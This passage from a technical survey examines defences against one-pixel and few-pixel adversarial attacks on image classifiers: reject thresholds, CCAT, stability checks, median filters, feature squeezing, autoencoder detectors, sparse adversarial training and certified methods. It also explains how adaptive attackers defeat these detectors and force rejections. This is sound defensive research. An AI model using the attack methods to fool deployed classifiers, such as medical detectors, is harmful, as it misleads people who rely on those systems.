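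Newer work doesn't fill the gap. Morshed and colleagues' 2026 review lists defences such as removing noise, compressing the image, reducing its colour detail and several kinds of training, but no plain confidence threshold. Morshed and colleagues mention tests on medical classifiers that recorded an uncertainty score and revealed "high-risk overconfident regions", but not how many errors a threshold would have stopped. They excluded papers that they couldn't retrieve or that didn't focus on one-pixel attacks, so a test of a threshold may exist elsewhere.

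Such a test would be simple on CIFAR-10. For each image that the network classifies correctly, a researcher would run the sweep of 8,192 changes and record the highest probability that any wrong class reaches. One sweep gives the result for every threshold, and plotting it against the share of clean images rejected would show how many clean images must be rejected for each level of protection. Testing all 10,000 images would take about 82 million evaluations, or a little over two hours at 10,000 images a second. The sweep would miss errors that need an intermediate colour, so the true number of accepted errors could be somewhat higher.

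### When the attacker wants a rejection

A threshold can also turn a failed attack into a nuisance. The classifier still answers "horse" after the attack on Vargas and Su's horse image, so the attack has no effect if there is no reject option. But a threshold of 0.9 makes the classifier decline to answer, and someone may have to look at the picture.

*JevBreak* (2026) reports how common this can be in a different setting, where it tested a 0.85 threshold on seven automated decision systems rather than on image classifiers. On four systems, the threshold worked as intended, and the attacker could change only 0.3% to 4.9% of the confident decisions to a wrong answer that stayed above it. On two others, the attacker could do this to about one confident decision in five. But failed attacks pushed 66% to 91% of the attacked confident decisions below 0.85, so an attacker who couldn't change the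 answers could still flood human reviewers with rejected cases.

No comparable figure is available for one-pixel attacks, though lowering the confidence is easier than changing the label. A picture with one serious rival label and a margin of 4 has a confidence of 0.98. An attacker must lower the margin by 6.2 to get a wrong label past a threshold of 0.9, but only by 1.8 to make the classifier reject the picture. Raising the threshold makes accepted errors rarer, but it also makes rejections easier to force.

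## Can a better reject rule catch them?

Better reject rules catch more few-pixel attacks than a plain confidence threshold, although stronger attacks have since erased much of the advantage that some of these rules first showed. In principle, one rule can stop every one-pixel attack on a picture that the classifier gets right, but it also rejects every clean picture whose label one pixel could change. On the networks that Su and colleagues tested, that means rejecting at least 23% to 35% of the correctly classified pictures.

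### Training a network to lose confidence

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to stay confident in the right label for every faint change up to some limit, ε. It doesn't determine what the network does beyond that limit, and confident errors often lie just past it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead taught networks to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, so that a threshold could reject the altered version. Their method, CCAT, repeats these steps:

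1. Pick a batch of training images and leave half of them unaltered.
2. For each image in the other half, search within ε for the change that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
3. Measure the largest change to any single value, d, and compute λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰.
4. Set a target for the altered image that gives the true class a share λ of the probability and spreads the rest evenly over all the classes.
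5. Adjust the weights to bring the network closer to these targets on the altered half and to the ordinary labels on the clean half.

With K classes, the target probability for the true class is

λ + (1 − λ)/K.

For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it falls very quickly:

| Largest change, as a share of ε | Target for the true class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.15 |
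| 100% | 0.10 |

The search in step 2 has the same objective as an adaptive attacker facing a threshold, while attacks in ordinary adversarial training only lower the true class's probability.

CCAT also avoids a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. If a cat picture and a dog picture lie within ε of each other, ordinary adversarial training trains the network to predict both "cat" and "dog" confidently at the same points, while CCAT trains it to have low confidence between them. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the CCAT network misclassified 10.1% before any rejection, compared with 8.3% for a network trained without adversarial examples and 16.6% to 19.4% for two other adversarially trained networks.

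Stutz and colleagues trained only on small changes to every pixel, with an ε of 0.03 on CIFAR-10. A typical one-pixel attack changes its pixel by about 0.5, so CCAT can only help if the network also has low confidence on kinds of changes it wasn't trained on.

### How CCAT did against few-pixel attacks

To test this, Stutz and colleagues set each network's threshold to reject at most 1% of its correct answers on clean images. They then ran several attacks on 1,000 test images and kept the most confident error for each image. The table gives the error rate among images with at least one version that passed the threshold. The L0 budget was 10 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers and 15 for handwritten digits:

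| Training or detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 83.7% | 92.3% |
| Adversarial training, half clean images | 74.4% | 73.6% | 23.9% |
| Adversarial training, no clean images | 72.3% | 89.4% | 13.9% |
| TRADES | 36.9% | not tested | 35.5% |
| MSD | 39.2% | not tested | 66.4% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 49.8% | 41.5% | not tested |
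| CCAT | 23.0% | 3.5% | 14.8% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that keeps a network's predictions on clean and altered images similar. MSD trains against three kinds of change at once. The Mahalanobis detector rejects images whose features inside the network lie far from those of every class.

In the first row, a plain threshold does badly against an adaptive attacker who can make ten changes. Aldahdooh and colleagues' threshold did far better, but their attacker didn't know about it. CCAT did much better than the ordinary network on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, TRADES is a more demanding comparison than Stutz and colleagues' own adversarially trained networks, although it uses a different, much larger network.

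Read literally, the budget counts single colour values, because the paper treats an image as a list of numbers and measures changes with the ordinary L0 norm. Ten values could cover between four and ten pixels. Either way, the budget allows every one-pixel change, so a one-pixel attacker can't do better than the best possible attack in this test.

The attacks may have been much weaker than the best possible ones. Some relied on gradients, which can mispredict the effect of a large colour change. CornerSearch, one of the black-box attacks, only tried to lower the true class's probability, though Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search did aim for confident errors. The test didn't include Sparse-RS. The 23.0% is therefore a minimum estimate of the error rate an attacker could cause with that budget.

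### Later attacks on CCAT

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, attacked CCAT again and found it much weaker than it had appeared in the original tests. They targeted each wrong class separately, maximised the logarithm of its probability and tried several step sizes. The logarithm helps because the gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the probability is close to zero, while the gradient of its logarithm doesn't.

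They counted an image as safe if the classifier classified the clean version correctly and no allowed change produced a wrong answer that the classifier accepted. With changes of up to 8 levels per value on CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues' attack left 43.7% of the images safe and the new one left 27.7%. With up to 16 levels, the figures were 38.2% and 8.8%. A third team, Pang, Zhang and colleagues, reported a similar drop in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021). CCAT's accuracy after rejection was 51.68% under a standard attack but 34.21% under one that tried every wrong class in turn.

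Chen and colleagues showed that the attacks in the original paper missed many accepted errors, which makes its L0 figures less reliable too. Their own attacks changed every pixel slightly, so their results don't give a corrected figure for few-pixel attacks.

### Estimating the true class's probability

Pang and colleagues paired the network's confidence with an estimate of what they call true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the correct label. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under attack, accuracy was 0.22% without rejection, 0.18% with a confidence threshold, and 100% with a threshold on true confidence. Nobody can use that last threshold in practice, because computing true confidence requires knowing the correct label, so Pang and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate it.

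The extra network takes the classifier's internal features as input and outputs a number A between 0 and 1. Multiplying A by the confidence gives the "rectified confidence". The ideal A is 1 if the classifier is right, and the true class's probability divided by the confidence if it is wrong. In the second case, this makes the rectified confidence equal to the true confidence.

Used together, the two numbers can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose A is always within ξ/2 of its ideal value, and the classifier rejects anything with a confidence c of 1/(2 − ξ) or less. For an accepted right answer, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so the rectified confidence is more than

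1/(2 − ξ) × (1 − ξ/2) = 1/2.

For an accepted wrong answer, the true class has a probability of at most 1 − c, so the rectified confidence is at most

(1 − c) + cξ/2 = 1 − c(1 − ξ/2) < 1/2.

In the cat example, the altered picture had a probability of 0.62 for dog and 0.34 for cat. If A is accurate to within 0.1, then ξ is 0.2 and the confidence threshold is 0.56, so the first check accepts "dog". The ideal A is 0.34/0.62 = 0.55, so A is at most 0.65. The rectified confidence is then at most 0.62 × 0.65 = 0.40, and the second check rejects the picture.

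The proof assumes that A is accurate on the attacked image, but an attacker can search for images where it isn't. The classifier's owner can't identify these images without the true labels. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only about half of the adversarial examples in their illustration met the theorem's conditions.

In practice, they used rectified confidence alone and set the threshold to reject at most 5% of correct answers. Under a standard attack of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network's accuracy was 58.21% with this rule, compared with 57.30% with plain confidence. They also designed attacks to fool the classifier and raise the rectified confidence at the same time, and report that their rule still did better than the alternatives.

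One of these adaptive attacks looked for the smallest change that would fool both parts. The required L2 distance rose from 0.87 for the classifier alone to 3.28 for both. If these distances use the 0–1 scale, 3.28 is beyond the 1.73 that one pixel can reach. But Pang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the rectified confidence exceeded the median for training images. A real system with that threshold would reject about half of such images, so the result is weak evidence about how a usable threshold would perform.

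In Chen and colleagues' tests, the small advantage of Pang and colleagues' rule disappeared. An adversarially trained network with the rule kept 48.8% of the images safe, compared with 50.0% for one with a plain confidence threshold.

### Checking whether the label is stable

Chen and colleagues' own rule runs a short attack on each image the system receives and rejects the image if its label changes, regardless of the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, this attack takes ten steps and can change each value by up to 0.0055, or 1.4 levels. The base network doesn't need retraining, but each answer requires ten extra forward and backward passes through it, plus a final check.

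An adaptive attacker has to find an image that keeps the same wrong label after the system's own attack. Chen and colleagues did this by maximising a wrong class's probability on both the submitted image and the version the system produces from it. The system's version comes from a ten-step search with no simple gradient, so they treated the two images as identical when calculating gradients, a reasonable approximation because the images differ so little.

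With changes of up to 8 levels, the adversarially trained network kept 47.6% of the images safe without rejection, 50.0% with a confidence threshold and 56.7% with the stability check. With up to 16 levels, the figures were 10.8%, 10.5% and 17.1%. Both reject rules could reject at most 5% of correct answers.

The stability check should catch one-pixel errors that lie just past the decision boundary, because a faint change can push them back across it. It would probably miss very confident errors, such as those on Su and colleagues' dog picture. Chen and colleagues didn't test few-pixel attacks.

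### Looking at inner layers

In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) looked for unusual activity inside the network. Even a small change can make an adversarial example look like an ordinary member of the wrong class at the last layer, so instead of relying on that layer, they trained a separate classifier on each of three layers and a fourth on those classifiers' outputs. All four are support vector machines with a kernel that makes each class's score fall as an input moves away from the training examples. The system rejects an image if no class scores above a threshold, so unlike softmax, it can reject inputs that resemble no class.

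Sotgiu and colleagues used an adaptive attacker that knows the whole system. It lowers the true class's score while raising that of the strongest wrong class, leaving out the reject option. The search therefore moves towards a confident error and away from images that the system would reject. They limited the L2 distance from the original image and gradually raised the limit.

As the changes grew, the system at first rejected more images. With larger changes, the altered images became indistinguishable from ordinary members of the wrong class, and rejection stopped working. The three-layer system still did better than a version that used only the last layer. Part of the system's protection came from a threshold that rejected 10% of unaltered images, far more than CCAT's 1%.

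These results don't carry over directly to one-pixel changes. In an early layer, such a change affects only a small patch of the features, so it may hardly alter the distance between two whole sets of features. A method that compares features patch by patch might detect it more easily.

### Making the system reject good images

All these tests count a rejected altered image as a success, even though an attacker may want to force rejections. Chen and colleagues tried to force rejections from systems that use a threshold by minimising their confidence. For the stability check, they searched for images whose label the system's own attack would change.

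The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that withstood attacks of up to 8 levels. In the last column, an image also fails if a change of 0.4 levels or less makes the system reject it:

| Reject rule | No accepted error | Also no forced rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Rectified confidence | 48.8% | 48.7% |
| Stability check | 56.7% | 56.7% |

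Chen and colleagues could make CCAT reject every image it had classified correctly. This follows from how CCAT is trained: its target confidence in the true class falls to 0.64 when the perturbation is 5% of ε, and to 0.41 when it is 10%. An ordinary 8-bit file can't store a change of 0.4 levels, but a change of one whole level would probably work too.

The stability check is also vulnerable if the attacker can make larger changes. When any rejection forced by a change of up to 8 levels counted as a failure, the share of safe images fell from 56.7% to about 44%. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, the share of safe images for one version of the system fell from 95.8% to 0.4%.

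Chen and colleagues argue that a rejection should be penalised less when the image has changed more, because a heavily altered image may be impossible to classify. That reasoning works less well for a single pixel. Recolouring a pixel is a very large change when measured by L-infinity, so rejecting the image would carry almost no penalty. But people can usually still recognise the picture, and a system that rejects it withholds an answer it could have given.

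### More robust networks can rank their errors worse

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* that making a network harder to fool often doesn't improve its reject option. They trained the same CIFAR-10 network with several kinds of adversarial training, attacked it with changes of up to 8 levels and checked whether its errors were the answers it was least sure about.

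Their main measure, AUGRC, is the average share of all images that the network answers wrongly as coverage rises from 0 to 100%. It depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If a network makes errors on a share e of the images and ranks every error below every right answer, its AUGRC is e²/2, so subtracting e²/2 gives a fairer comparison of the rankings. The table does this for one set of training conditions. AWP, which appears in two rows, also trains the network against small changes to its weights:

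| Training method | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC | Excess over a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.63% | 12.32% | 0.62 |
| TRADES | 52.92% | 12.82% | 1.74 |
| Standard with AWP | 53.57% | 11.64% | 0.86 |
| TRADES with AWP | 55.85% | 11.26% | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 11.27% | 1.67 |
| EV-AT | 55.38% | 10.70% | 0.75 |

IKL-AT, a 2024 method that keeps clean and altered predictions similar, was the most accurate under attack. But its excess was more than 2.5 times that of standard adversarial training, so a larger share of its errors ranked above correct answers. TRADES was also more accurate than standard training, but its AUGRC was worse even without the correction.

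With a different set of training conditions, Sournac and colleagues measured what share of attacked images a network could answer while keeping its error rate at 5%. TRADES with AWP could answer 26% and IKL-AT 23%. The remaining images, about three-quarters, would need a fallback, such as a person.

EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, is Sournac and colleagues' own method. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the class probabilities, so they are all equal when there is no evidence for any class. Training rewards evidence for the right class on clean images. It also searches for the faint change to an image that most alters the evidence, and penalises the size of that alteration. The system rejects an image when its class probabilities are too evenly spread.

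EV-AT averaged 71.84% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52% over clean and attacked images and four sets of training conditions. TRADES with AWP, the best of the earlier methods, averaged 70.29% accuracy and an AUGRC of 7.68%.

Sournac and colleagues' main attack, AutoAttack, is designed to change the label, not to get past a reject rule. This can matter a lot. After rejection, Pang and colleagues' network was 84.32% accurate under AutoAttack but 58.21% accurate under a standard gradient attack. They point out that AutoAttack returns the original clean image when it fails, and these images are easy to accept. An attack designed to cause confident errors would probably do more damage to all the networks in the table.

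The benchmark also leaves out most one-pixel attacks. Its other attacks allow an L2 distance of 128/255. An attacker who uses all of it on one pixel can change each channel by 74 levels, well below the average change in Su and colleagues' attack. The finding about ranking is still a warning for anyone who plans to add a threshold to a network trained against pixel changes, because higher robust accuracy alone doesn't show that the threshold will work.

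### Detecting two pixels means classifying one

A mathematical result limits what any reject rule can achieve. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) showed how to turn a system that reliably detects changes up to some distance into a classifier that withstands changes up to half that distance, though that classifier may be far too slow to use.

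The argument works for changed pixels. Suppose a system labels a clean picture correctly, and no change to two pixels or fewer makes it accept a wrong label. An attacker now changes one pixel. To recover the right label:

1. Give the altered picture to the system, and use its label if it accepts the picture.
2. If it rejects the picture, try every possible change to one pixel of the altered picture until the system accepts one, and use that label.

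The search always finds a picture that the system accepts, because the original is only one pixel away and the system accepts it. Every picture in the search differs from the original by at most two pixels, one changed by the attacker and one by the search. If the system's detection withstands two changed pixels, any picture it accepts in the search must have the right label, so the search classifies correctly even when an attacker has changed one pixel.

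On a CIFAR-10 picture, step 2 could take about 17 billion queries, but it will often end much sooner because any accepted picture is enough.

Tramèr's argument provides a plausibility check for claimed results. If Stutz and colleagues' 23.0% were the true error rate for CCAT with ten changes, at least 72% of the images would be safe after allowing for clean images that the threshold rejects. There would then be a slow classifier that is right on 72% of images when an attacker can make five changes. The CIFAR-10 network trained specifically against few-pixel attacks kept 72.9% accuracy with five changed pixels. If CCAT's budget counted whole pixels, a network not trained against such attacks would nearly match one that was, which is a reason to suspect that the attacks on CCAT were too weak. The result is less surprising if the budget counted single colour values.

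The argument gives no such limit for one-pixel attacks. Half a pixel is less than the smallest possible change, so detecting these attacks need not be as hard as withstanding even the smallest attack.

### A rule that catches every one-pixel attack

Chen and colleagues' stability check stops these attacks completely if it tests one-pixel changes instead of faint ones. The system then rejects a picture if some change to the colour of a single pixel would change its label.

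Suppose the classifier gets the original picture right and an attacker changes one pixel to produce a wrong label. Restoring that pixel would bring back the right label, so the check finds a label change and rejects the altered picture. This holds however confident the classifier is in the wrong label, and even if the attacker knows the rule.

The rule also catches every two-pixel attack on a picture that it accepts when clean. Undoing one of the two changes leaves a picture that is one pixel from the original. That picture must have the right label, or the rule would have rejected the original. If the two-pixel version has a wrong label, its label differs from this neighbour's, so the rule rejects the two-pixel version. This reverses Tramèr's argument by turning classification that withstands one changed pixel into detection that withstands two.

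The rule also rejects many right answers, because it rejects every clean picture that one pixel could flip. It rejects at least 23% to 35% of right answers on Su and colleagues' networks, while a threshold of 0.9 rejects 2.8% on Wu and colleagues' ordinary ResNet. Hong and colleagues' results for a ResNet18 suggest that some networks could lose far more.

The full check takes 17 billion queries for each picture it accepts. Trying only the eight extreme colours would reduce this to 8,192 queries but lose the guarantee, because the original colour may not be one of the eight. The shorter check might still catch most attacks, since several colours at the altered pixel could restore the right label. An attacker could also force rejections by altering a picture so that changing one more pixel would change its label.

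### Guarantees for prototype classifiers

If a classifier is simple enough, its owner can calculate, without trying every change, how changing one pixel can affect its answer. Brinkrolf and Hammer (2018) bound the smallest change that can alter the answer of a prototype classifier with a reject option in *Interpretable machine learning with reject option*. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) prove a related guarantee for prototype classifiers without a reject option in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*.

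The basic idea needs only the distances from an image to the prototypes. Suppose the nearest prototype, a cat, is 12 away and the nearest prototype of any other class is 14 away. Moving the image by some distance can bring it closer to the second prototype by at most that distance, and take it further from the first by at most the same amount. The label therefore can't change until the image has moved by at least

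(14 − 12) / 2 = 1.

One pixel can move a colour image by up to 1.73, so this calculation doesn't rule out a one-pixel attack. But the calculation allows for movement in any direction, and a one-pixel change is much more restricted. A pixel has three values between 0 and 1, so it contributes between 0 and 3 to a squared distance. Recolouring it can therefore change each squared distance by at most 3, and the gap between two of them by at most 6. The squared distances here are 144 and 196, a gap of 52. Even recolouring eight pixels would reduce this gap by at most 48, so the answer would still be "cat".

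A reject option extends the protection to pictures with smaller gaps. Suppose the classifier rejects any picture whose gap is 3 or less. To turn an accepted right answer into an accepted wrong one, an attacker must change the gap by more than 6, from more than 3 in favour of the right class to more than 3 in favour of a wrong one. One pixel can't produce a change that large. An attacker can still force a rejection, or turn a picture that the classifier would have rejected into an accepted wrong answer.

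These guarantees limit the effect of an attack but don't make the classifier accurate. Comparing raw pixels works poorly for recognising objects in photographs, because two pictures of the same cat in different positions can be far apart. Placing the prototypes among a neural network's internal features can improve accuracy, but then the limit of 3 no longer applies. One pixel can alter many features, so a guarantee would also need a proven limit on how much the pixel can change them.

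## Can filtering, special training or proofs protect against one-pixel changes?

A simple filter can erase an isolated bright pixel before the classifier processes the image, and training on few-pixel attacks makes a network harder to fool. For a small grey image, the classifier's owner can try every possible one-pixel change and prove that none of them works. Most published tests of filters and training used attackers who changed more than one pixel or didn't know about the defence, so the results don't directly show how well these defences stop a one-pixel attacker who knows about them.

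### How a median filter removes a pixel

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels in a small window around it. Here is a 3 by 3 patch of a grey image after an attacker has turned the centre almost white:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 55 | 51 |
| 54 | 250 | 53 |
| 50 | 56 | 52 |

The nine values in order are 50, 51, 52, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56 and 250. The fifth is 53, so the filter sets the centre to 53 and the bright pixel disappears. An averaging filter would set the centre to 75 and leave a smudge.

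Choosing another colour doesn't help the attacker here. The other eight values are 50, 51, 52, 52, 53, 54, 55 and 56, so the median lies between the fourth and fifth of these, 52 and 53, whatever the ninth is. The other eight values limit the median in the same way in each of the nine windows that contain the altered pixel. In a flat area, the filter therefore turns one large change into at most nine small ones.

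The limit is much looser at edges in the image. If four of the other eight pixels are at 50 and four are at 200, the attacker can set the filtered centre to anything from 50 to 200. An attacker who knows about the filter would therefore do better to change a pixel on an edge or in fine texture than one in a clear sky.

### Comparing the answers before and after filtering

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used filters to decide which images to reject. The system runs the network on the image and on a filtered copy, then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It rejects the image if this score, which ranges from 0 to 2, is above a threshold.

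In the cat example, the original probabilities were 0.80 for cat, 0.18 for dog and 0.02 for frog, and the altered picture's were 0.34, 0.62 and 0.04. If the filter restores the original probabilities exactly, the score is

0.46 + 0.44 + 0.02 = 0.92.

Xu and colleagues' threshold for a median filter on CIFAR-10 was about 1.13, so the system would accept the answer "dog". The stronger attack on the same picture gave probabilities of 0.07, 0.91 and 0.02. Its score is 0.73 + 0.73 + 0 = 1.46, so the system would reject that answer. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would reject the first error and accept the second, so using both rules would catch both errors.

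Xu and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network that was 94.84% accurate, using a 2 by 2 window. They chose the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images in one half of their data exceeded it, and measured detection on the other half. Two of their attacks change few pixels. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with a change to the whole image and keeps dropping the least important pixels. The other, JSMA, uses gradients to add influential pixels one step at a time. Xu and colleagues aimed each attack at two wrong labels, the next class in the list and the class that the network considered least likely:

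| Attack and target | Pixels changed | Average confidence | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 attack, next class | 1.9% | 98% | 98.1% |
| L0 attack, least likely class | 2.4% | 98% | 100% |
| JSMA, next class | 7.9% | 43% | 83.7% |
| JSMA, least likely class | 9.8% | 40% | 88.5% |

The filter detected nearly all of the most confident errors, which a confidence threshold misses. The median filter alone achieved these detection rates, each measured on only about 50 images. Adding two other filters raised the detection rate over all eleven attacks only from 83.6% to 84.5%, with false alarms on 4.9% of clean images. On ImageNet photographs, the combined system caught 98% and 100% of the L0 attacks, with false alarms on 8.3% of clean images.

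Xu and colleagues also tried reducing the number of colours. Rounding each channel to 16 levels caught only 0% to 19% of few-pixel attacks, because a pixel that has moved halfway across the colour scale is still far from its original colour after rounding.

The owner could also skip the comparison and classify the filtered image. This restored the right label on 76% to 88% of the images from the four few-pixel attacks, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%. With the comparison, the network still classifies the unfiltered image, so the filter loses right answers only when the comparison wrongly flags a clean image as an attack.

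The table's attacks changed between about 19 and 100 pixels, and a single pixel should be easier to remove. A 2 by 2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues use the larger, so two bright pixels in the same window can survive the filter but one can't. Whether the score would then pass the threshold depends on the probabilities. If the filter restores the right label with a confidence close to 1, the score is about

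2 × (1 − the true class's probability before filtering).

The score exceeds 1.13 only if that probability is below about 0.43. Su and colleagues' one-pixel errors on AllConv had an average confidence of about 57% on the original CIFAR-10 images, which leaves at most 43% for the true class. A typical error would therefore be close to the threshold even if the filter worked perfectly. Xu and colleagues didn't test the one-pixel attack, so these figures are only a guide.

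An attacker who knows about the filter can search for an image that fools the network and keeps the score low. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) introduced such an attack and concluded that feature squeezing is not an effective defence. The attack succeeded on every image against an early version of the handwritten-digit system. Xu and colleagues ran it against their final version, which had a much stricter threshold, and it succeeded on 68% of the images when any wrong label counted as a success.

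They argue that many of the resulting digits are unrecognisable, and that the attack succeeded only 1% of the time when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 of the full scale. A typical one-pixel attack exceeds that limit, so we can't infer much about such attacks from the 1% result. Making the filter partly random lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who allowed for the randomness raised it to about 47%.

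### An autoencoder for tissue images

Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022), in *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, built a detector specifically for one-pixel attacks. They tested it on attacks like those of Korpihalkola and colleagues against IBM's breast cancer detector. In an autoencoder, one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the image from that list. In a variational autoencoder, the first network produces a range of likely lists, and the second rebuilds the image from one sampled at random.

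Alatalo and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary tissue patches, compressing the 12,288 values in each patch to 500. It learned to rebuild what such patches have in common, so an attacker's bright dot is missing from the rebuilt version. The detector compares the two versions using

D = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|⁷)^(1/7),

where x stands for the image's values and y for the rebuilt ones. The seventh power makes one large difference count for more than thousands of small ones. Suppose every rebuilt value is off by 0.02, which gives a D of 0.08. If one pixel is off by 0.8 in all three channels, D rises to 0.94, about 12 times as much. With the ordinary straight-line distance, the same pixel would raise the result only from 2.2 to 2.6.

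The detector flagged 7,993 of 8,484 altered images, or 94%. Only 322 of the 8,484 alterations changed the classifier's answer, and the detector flagged all 322, so the true miss rate is probably below 1% for attacks of the same kind.

Alatalo and colleagues chose the threshold to balance missed attacks against false alarms, but they don't report the false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged every image would also have caught all 322 attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the system would be usable in a hospital. Tissue images also have very uniform colours, which makes a stray dot stand out. When the researchers gave the autoencoder a picture of a cat, it rebuilt the shapes well but got the colours badly wrong. A version for photographs would need different training and would have to avoid flagging bright dots that belong in the picture.

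The attacker could also choose a less conspicuous colour. In the example above, changing the pixel by 0.2 instead of 0.8 lowers D from 0.94 to 0.23, still about three times the normal value. Alatalo and colleagues point out that small colour changes often fail to change the classifier's answer, so the attacker needs a change large enough to fool the classifier but small enough to pass the detector. They didn't test attacks designed to do both.

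### What changes when the attacker knows about the detector

Defenses that look promising often fail such tests. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors they attacked, which came from seven papers. Against attacks designed for each detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

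One of the detectors was a handwritten-digit classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know about the extra class. An attacker who knew could treat the system as an ordinary classifier with eleven classes and aim for one of the ten digits. This worked every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

When the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner joined it to the classifier. They gave the combined network an extra class with the logit

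(detector's score + 1) × the classifier's largest logit.

A positive detector score means that the image looks like an attack. If the largest logit is 4, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 6, so it wins, while a score of −0.5 gives it a logit of 2, so an ordinary class wins. An attacker who makes an incorrect ordinary class win therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

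These attacks could change every pixel. A single pixel of a grey image can change by at most 1, less than half the average change that the attacks on digits needed. A one-pixel attacker therefore might not be able to defeat the same detectors, but the results still show that a high detection rate means little if the attacker didn't know about the detector.

Recent detectors have the same problem. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directly attacked four established kinds of detector, including a plain confidence threshold, and got 97% to 100% of their successful adversarial examples past them. Their own detector is a second network trained on attacks designed to fool it. On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful attacks got past it when they made faint changes to every pixel, as in its training, and 96% did when the changes were limited by L2 distance instead. Vashagh and Razavi-Far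 didn't test changes to a few pixels, and the gap between their two results suggests that a detector trained against one type of change may not protect against another.

### Training on few-pixel attacks

Sparse adversarial training (sAT) trains a network on images with a limited number of strongly changed pixels. It uses sPGD to make the changes. This attack gives every pixel an adjustable score for whether to change it, and alternates between gradient steps on the scores and gradient steps on the colours. When it stops making progress, it picks a new set of pixels. The training repeats three steps:

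1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Use sPGD to find changes to at most 120 pixels, about 12% of a CIFAR-10 image, that make the network as wrong as possible.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network gives the altered images their right labels.

A variant called sTRADES uses the same kind of changes in TRADES training. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests one CIFAR-10 network of each kind with a budget of 20 pixels. The table gives the share of test images that each network still classified correctly:

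| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| sPGD, first version | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| sPGD, second version | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GreedyPixel | 73.5% | 83.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| sPGD, Sparse-RS and GRS combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |

Testing the sAT network only with sPGD, the attack used to train it, would suggest that it withstands 20-pixel attacks on three-quarters of the images. The combined attacks reduce that to less than a third. The last row is the strongest result, but it is still only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

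Part of the reason is that the gradient is misleading on these networks. Partway through a search, the correlation between the gradient's prediction of the effect of changing another pixel and the true effect was −0.29 on the sAT network and −0.13 on the sTRADES network. sPGD follows the gradient without checking whether each step helped, while Sparse-RS and GRS do check.

The training still gives protection. Nine networks trained to resist other kinds of change classified only 2.6% to 11.1% of the images correctly under the same combined attacks.

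A network's true robust accuracy must be at least as high for one pixel as for 20, because an attacker who can change 20 pixels can also change just one. But 31.9% and 56.3% are only upper limits on true robust accuracy for 20 pixels, so they don't guarantee any level of protection against one-pixel changes.

### Trying every change to a small grey image

A standard handwritten-digit image is grey and 28 by 28 pixels. It has 784 pixels, and each can take 255 values other than its own, so the number of one-pixel variants is

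784 × 255 = 199,920.

At 10,000 images a second, a computer can check every one-pixel variant of the image in 20 seconds. If the label never changes, no one-pixel attack on it can succeed. The check can also record the highest confidence that any wrong class reaches. Rejecting every prediction at or below that confidence would stop every one-pixel error on the image.

The method soon becomes too slow. With two changed pixels, the same image has about 20 billion variants, which would take 23 days to check. At the same speed, checking the 17 billion one-pixel variants of a CIFAR-10 image would take about 20 days. Proofs for colour images or for more than one changed pixel need a way to cover many variants at once.

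### Guarantees from random selections of pixels

One defense is to build a classifier that can't depend too much on any single pixel. Levine and Feizi (2020) do this in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Their classifier labels an image many times, each time using only a small random selection of its pixels with the rest blanked out, and outputs the most common label.

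Suppose each selection keeps 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. An altered pixel then appears in 4.9% of all possible selections. The other 95.1% are identical before and after the attack, so their votes can't change. If "cat" has 60% of the votes and "dog" has 35%, the attacker can at most lower "cat" to 55.1% and raise "dog" to 39.9%, so "cat" still wins. The label is safe from every one-pixel attack if its lead is more than twice 4.9%, or 9.8 percentage points.

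With r altered pixels, the share of selections that contain at least one of them is

1 − C(974, r) / C(1,024, r),

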